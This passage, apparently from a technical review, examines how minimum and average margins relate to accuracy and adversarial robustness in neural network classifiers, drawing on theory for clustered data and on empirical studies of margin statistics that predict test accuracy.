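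With high probability over the training data, every KKT point then labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but a single vector of length at most a constant times √(d/k) changes its prediction on nearly all of them. The vector is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. Some network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8 at nearly every new input.

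The trained network is not robust because it remains sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, like the linear classifier whose weight vector is the signed sum of the centres. That classifier labels these data almost perfectly, but its margins are only of order √(d/k). Near an input from one cluster, the robust network responds only to that cluster's direction.

As Wu and Yu say, ordinary training thus generalises well but leaves the network open to attack. Here, however, the minimum and average input margins do not conflict, because the fragile network has small margins at nearly every new input, while the robust network has large ones. The proof of accuracy uses the form that the KKT conditions give to the weights, which ensures that neurons of the right sign respond to every cluster, and it does not rely on a large input margin.

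The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. On tightly packed clusters, it is as accurate as the trained network, but only perturbations of order √d can change its answers. The fragility therefore comes from the trained network rather than from the data. This is evidence against the strong reading of "inherent" in the fourth part of the claim, under which no classifier could have large margins of both kinds.

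The theorem is informative only for very large problems. The two networks' robustness differs by a factor of order √k, where k is the number of clusters, so the gap is large only when there are many clusters. With d = 10,000 and orthogonal centres, the assumptions allow at most 26 clusters when σ is 0.01, and none when σ is 1. At σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions. These limits come from the constants in the proof, and the effect may appear in much smaller problems.

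### Feature averaging

The KKT theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training and do not specify what individual neurons learn. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They used similar clustered data with exactly orthogonal centres and trained only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, starting from very small random weights.

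Every positive neuron ends up pointing roughly towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron towards the average of the negative ones. The network then resembles the two-neuron network in the table above. Its accuracy on new data is nearly perfect but falls almost to zero under perturbations of order √(d/k), so the fragility does not depend on infinite training.

The proof requires the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least as fast as k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, ignoring constants, that means 10 billion dimensions and 10 million examples. Li and colleagues say that these conditions may not be the tightest possible, and their simulation showed feature averaging with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

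They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the network learns to identify the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligns with a single centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. The result also depends on which of the accurate networks gradient descent finds, because some networks identify every cluster correctly and are still fragile.

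To test the idea on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and divided the MNIST digits into even and odd. For each data set, they trained one deep network on the two merged classes and another on the original ten, then compared both on the two-class problem. The networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy than those trained with two as the attacks grew stronger. This fits the theory, but more detailed labels also give a network more information in general, so the comparison does not isolate feature averaging as the cause.

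### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the neurons instead. Their activation function, pReLU, replaces a neuron's output max(0, w·x) with

max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹.

For an input x of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w, so p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input responds a quarter as strongly as it would with the ordinary ReLU, while one aligned with the input responds just as strongly.

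This alters the early phase of training, when the weights are tiny and the neurons mostly change direction. Each positive neuron turns towards a signed sum of the examples that activate it. With ReLU, the examples have equal weight in that sum, so the neuron turns towards the average of its class. With p = 3, examples already close to the neuron's direction have much more weight, so the neuron tends to settle on a single cluster.

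Min and Vidal worked out how robust the two resulting classifiers are. If the k cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1, and the examples lie close to them, the averaging classifier fails at perturbations of size about 1/√k and the other at about √2/2 for any k. With ten clusters, those sizes are 0.32 and 0.71. Both classifiers label unperturbed inputs accurately.

In 2024, the claim that training leads to these two classifiers was only a conjecture, supported by simulations and a partial analysis. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU part of it in their setting. Smorodinsky and colleagues report that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow with pReLU finds robust classifiers, again for two-layer networks and clustered data.

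The theory fits real data less well than the results might suggest. In tests on even and odd MNIST digits, two-layer pReLU networks became more robust as p increased and were slightly more accurate on unperturbed images than ReLU networks. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and Min and Vidal attribute the gain to more varied internal representations. Higher values of p also helped on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, when the pReLU network took its input features from a pretrained deep network.

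Adversarial training is the more common remedy, and it changes the problem that the KKT theorems describe. For the nearly orthogonal points above, the network with one neuron per example labels every perturbed input correctly, even when the perturbation radius is of order √d. The theorems about ordinary training therefore do not imply that adversarial training must also produce a fragile network, or that gradient descent on perturbed examples will find a robust one.

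### The optimiser's norm and the attacker's norm

So far, we have measured both weights and perturbations by their Euclidean length. Other training algorithms favour weights that are small in other norms, and for a linear classifier, the norm determines which attacks it resists best. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can lower the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the changes can instead total at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can lower the output by ε times the largest absolute weight.

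For example, take training points at (3, 2) and (−3, −2), with opposite labels and no intercept. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, favours a small sum of absolute weights and leads to w = (1/3, 0). Sign descent, which changes all weights by the same amount at each step, favours a small largest weight and leads to w = (1/5, 1/5). The largest attacks that each classifier withstands are:

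| Training algorithm | Largest change to any coordinate | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | 2.6 | 4.33 |
| Sign descent | 2.5 | 5 |

A mismatch between the two norms therefore reduces robustness, even though each algorithm maximises a minimum margin. When the norms match, the implicit bias can improve robustness. Min and Vidal credit Faghri and colleagues (2021) with showing this for linear regression.

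For networks, Tsilivis and colleagues (2025) extended Lyu and Li's theorem to this family of algorithms, with ‖θ‖ measured in the norm that defines the algorithm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, added two common optimisers. Adam favours keeping the largest weight small, as it does in linear classifiers. Muon, which adjusts a whole weight matrix at a time, favours matrices that don't stretch any vector by much.

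In two-layer networks trained on 2,048 MNIST digits until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, gradient descent, Muon and the sign-based methods, which include Adam, each achieved the largest margin in their own norm. These norms all measure weights, and in a network, unlike in a linear classifier, a norm on the weights does not translate directly into a norm on input perturbations. The paper leaves the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

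The proofs for Adam and Muon assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. They also assume that the learning rate shrinks quickly. For a network with L = 3, it must fall faster than t^(−2/3), where t is the training time.

The learning-rate condition matters a great deal. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies rates that shrink more slowly or stay constant, which are more common in practice. It proves that for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, trained with a constant rate and L above 2, no single convex measure of the weights, and therefore no norm, describes what Adam favours on all data sets and from all starting points. Adam still reaches a KKT point of a margin problem, but with a weighted Euclidean norm whose weighting depends on the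 path that training took. Two runs on the same data can therefore favour different margins, so it is hard to predict how robust a network will be just from knowing that it was trained with Adam.

### How long a robust solution takes

Whether the implicit bias works against robustness depends on the geometry of the data. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a case in which it helps. The inputs are single numbers, with a negative training example at −1 and a positive one at +1, and the network has two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss, it moves the boundary to 0. Both points then have a margin of 1, which is the largest possible minimum margin for a classifier with a single boundary between them.

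Gradient descent with ordinary steps also converges to the best minimum margin, but the gap shrinks only like 1/log t. This rate was already known for linear classifiers, but proving it for a non-linear network required a new argument. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). During training, the numerator converges to a value fixed by the initial weights, while the denominator grows like log t.

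Training commonly starts with random weights and zero biases. If the two weights have the right signs, the boundary begins at 0. Training moves it away from 0 because the two neurons learn at different speeds, then brings it back very slowly. With initial weights of 2.85 and −0.25 and a step size of 0.3, the update equations give a boundary at about 0.09 after a million steps and 0.06 after a billion.

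The delay seems severe if the margin must be nearly optimal. In simulations from 10,000 random starts, 2,368 runs reached a low training loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator settled at 1 or more, so coming within 1% of the best margin would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. In the example with a million steps, though, the network's minimum margin is only about 9% below the best possible, whereas the networks in the earlier table fell short by factors of 35 or more.

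Training first lowers the minimum margin and then slowly restores it, while the average margin stays the same. When the boundary is at x, anywhere between the two points, the margins are 1 − x and 1 + x, so their average is 1.

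## Measurements of both margins while networks train

The theorems about trained networks cover special data or training that continues forever. Wu and Yu measured both margins while training seven models on real images. Their measurements are the main evidence for the third part of the claim, that ordinary training raises the minimum margin and lowers the average.

### The seven models

The simplest model is logistic regression on MNIST's zeros and ones, which a linear classifier can separate. Its margins can be computed exactly because it is linear. The minimum margin rose throughout training and approached that of the hard-margin SVM. The average margin fell sharply in the early epochs (passes through the training data) and then kept falling. Both trends continued after the training error reached zero.

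Overfitting does not explain the fall in the average margin, since the test error never rose and the margin fell on test images too. Theory predicts the same pattern for a linear classifier that starts from small weights.

The other six models had to tell apart all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each data set, Wu and Yu trained a linear model for 1,000 epochs and two networks for 200 epochs each. One network had a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, and the other was a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. Wu and Yu report that the minimum margin rose and the average margin fell in all but one case. The exception was the average margin of the convolutional network on MNIST, which varied only between about 0.94 and 1.08, and they suspect estimation error.

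### How they estimated distance

For the networks, Wu and Yu divided the output margin by a local Lipschitz constant. They estimated the constant as the steepest gradient among 51,200 random points within distance 5 of each image. They repeated this at ten checkpoints between epochs 1 and 200, on a random subset of 500 images.

The estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound on the margin and may be too high, because random points can miss the place where the network is steepest. It may also be too low, because the constant covers a much larger region than necessary. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so if the random points are spread evenly, practically all of them lie more than 4.9 from a CIFAR-10 image, while the estimated average margins of the two CIFAR-10 networks are below 0.2. If a network becomes steeper far from the data during training, its estimated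 margins will fall even if the boundary does not move.

The small sample is a particular problem for measuring the minimum margin. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance of including the one with the smallest margin. The smallest margin in the sample is typically near the 0.2nd percentile of margins across all the images.

### Average margins that contradict robust accuracies

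Markov's inequality showed earlier that the figures for the convolutional network on MNIST are inconsistent. A stricter check uses robust accuracy at all four radii that Wu and Yu tested. Robust accuracy ρ can only fall as the radius grows, so on CIFAR-10, where the radii were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the area under the curve is at least

0.1 × (ρ(0.1) + ρ(0.2) + ρ(0.3) + ρ(0.4)).

This area equals the average margin with negative margins set to zero. On MNIST the radii were 0.5 apart, so the factor is 0.5. For ordinary training, the results are:

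| Network | Reported average margin | Smallest average that fits the robust accuracies | Robust accuracy at the largest radius | Markov's limit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5.06% | 40% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.01 | 1.81 | 87.52% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.17 | 0.09 | 9.95% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.09 | 0.17 | 36.27% | 22.5% |

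Both convolutional networks fail both checks.

Wu and Yu's attack appears to have missed some adversarial examples. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back when it leaves the allowed radius. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network's robust accuracy fell from 54% to 40% between radii 0.1 and 0.2, but only to 37% and then 36% at larger radii. An attack can stop making progress like this when a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss almost vanishes. Wu and Yu note that running more than 1,000 steps made little difference, but extra steps would not help if the gradient had almost vanished. Another ordinarily trained convolutional network in the longer version of their paper had almost the same accuracy on unperturbed MNIST digits, but its robust accuracy at radius 2.0 was only 22.64%.

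The paper's two versions differ in whether they use a signed or an absolute average, but this can't explain the discrepancy on MNIST. The convolutional network mislabels under 1% of the test images, and Wu and Yu's conference poster shows that they limited each estimate to between −5 and 5, so switching between the two averages changes the result by less than 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the network mislabels 21% of the images. A signed average could resolve the discrepancy there only if the mislabelled images lay at least 0.37 from the boundary on average, farther than the correctly labelled ones.

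Both versions report the same average, 0.17, for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, which mislabels 46% of the test images. At least one definition therefore does not match the published figures.

### Bounding the distance from below and above

These problems arise because the exact distance is hard to compute. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, and finding the nearest boundary point within one such region is easy. But 1,024 hidden neurons allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns of activity, and the nearest boundary point may lie in any of many regions. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves it quickly for every network. Exact solvers can handle small networks. For larger ones, certification methods compute a lower bound on the distance by replacing each neuron with a simpler range of possible outputs, but this bound can get looser with each layer.

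Attacks give upper bounds on an image's distance to the decision boundary. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) reviews the main methods. The estimate that needs the least compute is the length of a single DeepFool step, which is the output margin divided by the length of its gradient at the image. This estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. FAB, a later attack, adds random restarts to DeepFool and steers each step back towards the original image. It finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool but takes longer.

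Some researchers have instead searched along random directions, which greatly overestimates the distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random line typically meets a flat boundary about 80 times farther away than the boundary's nearest point.

For greater precision, Mouton used a general-purpose optimiser to find the closest point where the correct class and a rival class have equal scores, and repeated the search for each rival. This took almost nine million optimisation runs for each of two data sets, spread over 240 processor cores.

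Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, still describe an exact search for the nearest boundary point as infeasible in deep networks. They searched approximately for this point for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for boundary points in up to 49 further directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, so an attack that misses the closest point may still find one at a similar distance. The search could have missed closer points, so the distances it found are upper bounds.

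Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter.

### A single cause for both trends

Even accurate measurements of a rising minimum and a falling average would not prove a trade-off. The minimum is negative while a model still mislabels any point, so halving every distance raises the minimum, and it also lowers the average if the average is positive. Suppose that four points have margins of −1, 1, 2 and 4. Halving them raises the minimum from −1 to −0.5 and lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.75, but the model gains nothing in return for its lower average.

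This could explain the curves that Wu and Yu measured on test images for all six ten-class models, since even their most accurate network mislabels about four in every 500 test images. It could also explain the training curves of the two linear models, because Wu and Yu describe these data as not linearly separable. For the four networks, it could explain the training curves only until the network labels all the sampled training images correctly. After that, the minimum is positive, and a general shrinking of distances would lower it.

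This explanation does not fit the zeros and ones, where the minimum margin kept rising after the training error reached zero. The clearest evidence of a real trade-off between the two margins therefore comes from a linear classifier, for which theory already predicts one.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that distances do shrink on both sides of the boundary. They used DeepFool after every epoch to measure distances for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The average distance was very small before training, jumped in the first epoch and then declined. Wu and Yu first measured each network at epoch 1, so they would have missed the initial rise.

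Misclassified images lay much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, and the distance shrank for both groups during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of these images, the image joins the correctly classified group with a tiny margin and lowers that group's average. They add that this explains only part of the decline in the average.

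The decline depended on how the networks were trained. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with attacked versions, the average margin on Fashion-MNIST stayed much higher than under ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly over training and ended nearly twice as high as under ordinary training, with almost no errors on training or test images. The same architecture can therefore combine high accuracy with a larger average margin, at least on easy data. Mickisch and colleagues didn't track the minimum margin, and they postponed their CIFAR-10 results to a later version.

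### Longer training can raise the average

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found the opposite trend late in training. They studied networks that continue training after fitting essentially every example. They combined three architectures with seven image data sets and ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each combination. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the image's length, was generally larger at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. The median increase was 0.025 and the mean was 0.245, so the increase must have been far larger for a few combinations than for the rest. Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, by a median of 0.35 percentage points.

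Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, tracked the smallest output margin, normalised by the size of the weights, in convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant learning rate, the margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. They also report that robustness to Euclidean perturbations improved noticeably on both training and test images as this margin grew. But raising the learning rate drove the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than in normal training.

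These results are hard to reconcile with the continued decline that Wu and Yu report. Differences in training may partly explain the disagreement. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's inputs to a standard mean and spread. Wu and Yu mention neither in their description of ordinary training. The architectures and the methods of estimating distance also differ, and none of these studies isolates the cause. DeepFool may also find less efficient perturbations as networks become more confident, which would look like a rise in the margin.

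### Flattening and neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues' main finding concerns the last hidden layer, whose outputs feed the network's final linear classifier. Late in training, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

1. The representations of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long, measured from their common centre, and equally far apart.
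3. The final classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means.
4. The network predicts whichever class has the nearest mean.

Full collapse would remove any conflict between the minimum and average hidden margins in that layer. Suppose that C equally large classes have each collapsed to a point at most R from the centre. The margins of two classes can't add up to more than the distance between their points, because the line joining them crosses the boundary. Averaging over all pairs of classes gives

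average hidden margin ≤ R √(C / (2(C − 1))).

With equally spaced means and the nearest-mean rule, every class has exactly this margin, so both the minimum and the average are as large as possible. For ten classes, the margin is about 0.75R.

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, checked how far real training goes in this direction by recording the normalised output margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images over 200 epochs. With both batch normalisation and weight decay, the margins became more equal over time, though more so for some classes than others. Without either one, they saw no clear flattening. They describe the distribution after 200 epochs of a separate experiment as "far from flat", with a few small margins, a similar number of large ones and a flatter middle range.

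They also found that the images with the smallest margins vary between training runs. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 60% of their 200 lowest-margin images. In another test, they trained a network until it fitted all 50,000 images, then continued training on only the 200 with the smallest margins. Test accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points with the best settings, but could fall by 25 points with large batches. The network had already learned from the full data set, so the best result shows only that a few images can be enough for the last stage of training.

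Vardi and colleagues' theorem about nearly orthogonal data showed that equal output margins don't imply large input margins. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) also found no consistent link between neural collapse and robustness. Adversarial training produced strong collapse on both unperturbed and perturbed images, but TRADES, another method of training for robustness, produced none.

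### Networks trained on wrong labels

Corrupted labels also help show how the two margins relate to accuracy. Mouton measured input margins in networks of different widths after training. Some networks were trained on clean data, and others on data in which Mouton had given random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Nearly all the networks fitted their training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones.

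The average margin and accuracy on new images both tended to grow with width, whether or not some labels were wrong. Mislabelled images had smaller margins than correctly labelled ones in the same network. They also greatly reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images in networks of every width. When Mouton instead replaced the same share of images with random noise and left the labels unchanged, the other images' margins in the widest networks were about as large as with clean data, and accuracy hardly changed.

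In the wider MNIST networks trained on wrong labels, some mislabelled images had margins far below the median. These networks were still more accurate than the narrower ones and had larger average margins. Width may have caused both differences, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger average margin makes a network more accurate.

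## Which margin statistics predict test accuracy across trained networks

Width is one of many settings that can affect both margins and accuracy. Several research groups have trained many networks with different settings, computed margin statistics from the training data alone, and checked which statistics predict test accuracy. These experiments test one reading of the first part of the claim, that networks with larger minimum margins tend to be more accurate.

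### Predicting the gap from hidden margins

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 756 networks. They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 32-layer residual networks (which have connections that skip layers) on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks differed in width, weight decay, normalisation and several other settings. For some of the convolutional networks, 20% of the training images had wrong labels.

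Jiang and colleagues used only the training images for which a network predicted the training label, even if that label was wrong. They estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary, at the input and at three hidden layers, as the length of a single DeepFool step. Distances at hidden layers have an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes no prediction, but it makes distances in the representation between them ten times longer. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the overall spread of the representations at that layer.

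They then reduced each layer's distribution to five numbers: the median, the first and third quartiles, and the lower and upper fences (the smallest and largest values that are not outliers). A linear regression predicted the generalisation gap from the logarithms of all 20 numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

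| Predictors | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers at each of four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Mean and four higher moments at each of four layers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Best single number, at each of four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Five numbers at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Five numbers at the input only | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

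On networks left out of the fit, the 20 margin statistics still explained 81% to 96% of the variation. For comparison, Bartlett and colleagues' spectrally normalised output margins reached 0.73 on the convolutional networks.

Input margins alone predicted test accuracy fairly well on two of the three sets, but they predicted almost nothing on the residual networks for CIFAR-10. They were even slightly smaller in a convolutional network with 85% test accuracy than in one with 55%, although the hidden margins were larger.

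The quartiles and the moments of the margin distribution worked about equally well, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that the distribution matters for generalisation, not the smallest or largest margin. The regression does not show that larger margins are always better, because its coefficients differ in sign. At the second hidden layer of the convolutional networks, they were 1.40 for the median, −3.79 for the third quartile and 2.25 for the upper fence, so the prediction depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the size of the margins.

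### A statistic close to the minimum

The lower fence is the smallest distance that is no more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile. If the third quartile is more than 5/3 times the first, the cutoff for outliers is negative, so no small distance counts as an outlier and the lower fence is the minimum margin of the images that the network fitted.

In the convolutional networks, the lower fence was the strongest single predictor of the generalisation gap at all four layers. At the input, its F-score, which measures the strength of the association, was 306, compared with 114 for the next best statistic. Results for the residual networks were less consistent. On CIFAR-100, the strongest predictor overall was the upper fence at the first hidden layer, and the lower fence was the strongest only at the last of the three hidden layers.

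An F-score has no sign, so this apparent evidence for the minimum margin doesn't show whether a large minimum goes with a small generalisation gap or a large one. Jiang and colleagues wanted a wide range of gaps, so they used heavy weight decay to stop some of the networks from fitting their training data. These networks have small gaps because their training accuracy is low too. Some of the images they do fit are probably very close to the boundary, which would make their lower fences tiny. In these networks a small minimum would therefore go with a small gap, and the published scores don't separate this effect from any real benefit of a large minimum.

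### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Banburski and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks to tell cars from birds in CIFAR-10. They used the same architecture and settings for every network and varied only the standard deviation of the random starting weights, from 0.01 to 0.05. For each network, they sorted the normalised output margins of the 10,000 training images and measured the area under the resulting curve. Apart from a cutoff they applied, this area is the average margin multiplied by the number of images.

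Banburski and colleagues put the networks into groups of ten, and the groups with a larger area had a lower average test error. They also counted the images whose margin was within 0.01 of the network's smallest margin. Networks with more of these images had a higher test error on average. This count measures how crowded the bottom of the distribution is, and it can be high or low whatever the size of the smallest margin. They suggested that the smallest margin itself might predict test error, but they plotted only the area and the count.

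Averages over groups hide how much individual networks depart from the trend, and Banburski and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. The scale of the initial weights could also affect margins and accuracy separately.

In 1,000 trials, Banburski and colleagues replaced one training image with a test image and continued training. Replacing the image with the smallest margin changed the test loss more than replacing a random one. This fits the theory that low-margin points dominate late training, but it doesn't show that a larger minimum margin makes a network more accurate.

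### A public collection of 550 networks

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, "Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning", provided a common test for such statistics. Its organisers supplied 550 trained image classifiers, divided into eight tasks. Within each task, the networks were trained on the same data with different settings. Entrants were given the networks and their training data, and had to rank the networks in each task by generalisation gap. All the networks had nearly zero training loss, so this ranking is practically the same as one by test accuracy. This avoids the earlier study's difficulty with underfitted networks.

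Mouton and colleagues used the collection to compare average margins measured in different ways. For each network, they averaged over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They tested ordinary input margins, hidden margins and constrained margins, which are input margins measured only along the directions in which the training images vary most.

These directions are the first few principal components of the training data. The images vary most along the first component, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the earlier ones. Mouton and colleagues plotted the variance of the components in descending order and kept the components before the curve levels off, which left between three and eight.

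Let g be the gradient of the correct class's lead over a rival class, and let p₁, …, pₘ be the chosen components, each of length 1. If the network were linear, the shortest perturbation built from these components alone that brings the two classes level would have length

output margin / √((p₁·g)² + … + (pₘ·g)²).

The ordinary input margin has the full length of the gradient g as its denominator. The constrained margin uses only the part of g that lies in the chosen directions, so it is never smaller than the ordinary margin. Because networks are not linear, Mouton and colleagues repeated this step as DeepFool does, but moved only a quarter of the estimated distance each time and clipped the pixels to their allowed range.

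The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation between margin and test accuracy. This is the share of network pairs in a task in which the network with the larger margin is more accurate, minus the share in which it is less accurate. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task (there is no task 3) | Input, single step | Input, full DeepFool | First hidden layer | All hidden layers | Constrained |
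|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2: house numbers | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 5: CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 6: flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 7: pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
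| 9: CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

An average correlation of 0.66 corresponds to ordering about 83% of pairs of networks correctly, and 0.24 to about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary input margin predicted accuracy well on the house-number task and poorly on most others. The full DeepFool search finds the boundary more accurately than a single step, but using it lowered the average correlation to 0.09. Crude estimates are therefore unlikely to explain the weak link between input margins and accuracy.

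Hidden-layer margins predicted test accuracy better, but the results depended on the layer. The last hidden layer scored 0.83 in task 1 but 0.11 in task 4, while the first scored 0.58 and 0.80. Nobody yet has a way to tell in advance which layer will work.

The competition's own score also checks that a statistic does more than detect a setting, such as depth, that correlates with accuracy. On the four tasks hidden from entrants, constrained margins averaged 27.0, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry and less than 1 for single-step input margins. Mouton and colleagues did not use these four tasks to develop their method.

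### Why the direction matters

A small example shows how a network can be accurate without being robust. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is unrelated to the class, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. We can compare two linear classifiers, with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10).

Both classifiers are almost perfectly accurate. The second makes a mistake only if the second coordinate is at least ten standard deviations from its mean, which practically never happens in new data. But an attacker can choose the perturbation, and the average input margin is 1 for the first classifier and only about 0.1 for the second, which correctly predicts that the second is much less robust. The constrained margin, measured along the first coordinate (also the first principal component), averages 1 for both, which correctly predicts that they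 are equally accurate.

Images have many directions like the second coordinate. In an example that Mouton and colleagues cite from Stutz and colleagues, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image. A network's response to bright border pixels has no effect on its test accuracy, but an attacker can exploit it. Stutz and colleagues also found that most adversarial examples lie outside the region that contains images of their class.

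If this explanation is right, margins should predict accuracy less well along components with less variance. Mouton and colleagues checked this on tasks 1 and 4 by measuring distances within blocks of ten components, such as components 1 to 10 and 100 to 109. The correlation gradually fell in later blocks and became negative in task 1. The boundary was also closer along components 100 to 1,000 than along the first few, which suggests that they account for part of the networks' weakness to attack. Beyond component 1,000, the search often failed to find the boundary, so the results there provide little evidence.

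All of these statistics are averages, but the average correlation rises from 0.24 or less to 0.66 when only the directions change. Where a distance is measured seems to matter at least as much as how the distances are summarised. This fits poorly with Guo and Zhang's proposal that the minimum goes with accuracy and the average with robustness. An average can predict accuracy well if it leaves out the directions most useful to attackers. The minimum has much less direct support, since the only statistic here that comes close to it is the lower fence, whose sign is uncertain.

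The results support a weaker version of the claim, that average input margin and accuracy are largely unrelated, but they do not show a consistent trade-off. If more accurate networks generally had smaller average margins, the correlations in both input columns of the table would be clearly negative. With an average of about 70 networks per task, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.16 in either direction. Only two values, both from the full DeepFool search, are below −0.16.

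Constrained margins also have weaknesses. In several tasks, shallow and deep networks followed separate trends, so the same margin could correspond to high accuracy at one depth and lower accuracy at another. In Task 5, the correlation reached only 0.4, even with 270 components. But in the tasks where the method did poorly, no network with a large constrained margin had low accuracy. Mouton and colleagues suggest that a large constrained margin may always help, even where other factors also determine accuracy.

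### From prediction to cause

A statistic may predict accuracy without influencing it. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) tested this for normalised output margins by training "twin networks", pairs whose margin distributions almost coincide. At each of several widths, it compared 1,000 pairs in which the twins were trained by different procedures, and the two procedures led to different test accuracies. Because the margin distributions were nearly identical, no summary of them, whether the minimum, the average or a quartile, could account for the difference.

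In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to evaluate over 40 proposed generalisation measures, and reported "surprising failures" among them.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many such measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter them greatly while test error hardly moves. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with two optimisers, seven learning rates, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Then they looked at pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other, and calculated the factor by which each measure typically differed:

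| Measure | Typical factor between networks of equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse of the 10th-percentile margin | 1.2 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of the layers' stretching factors, divided by the margin | about 10²⁸ |

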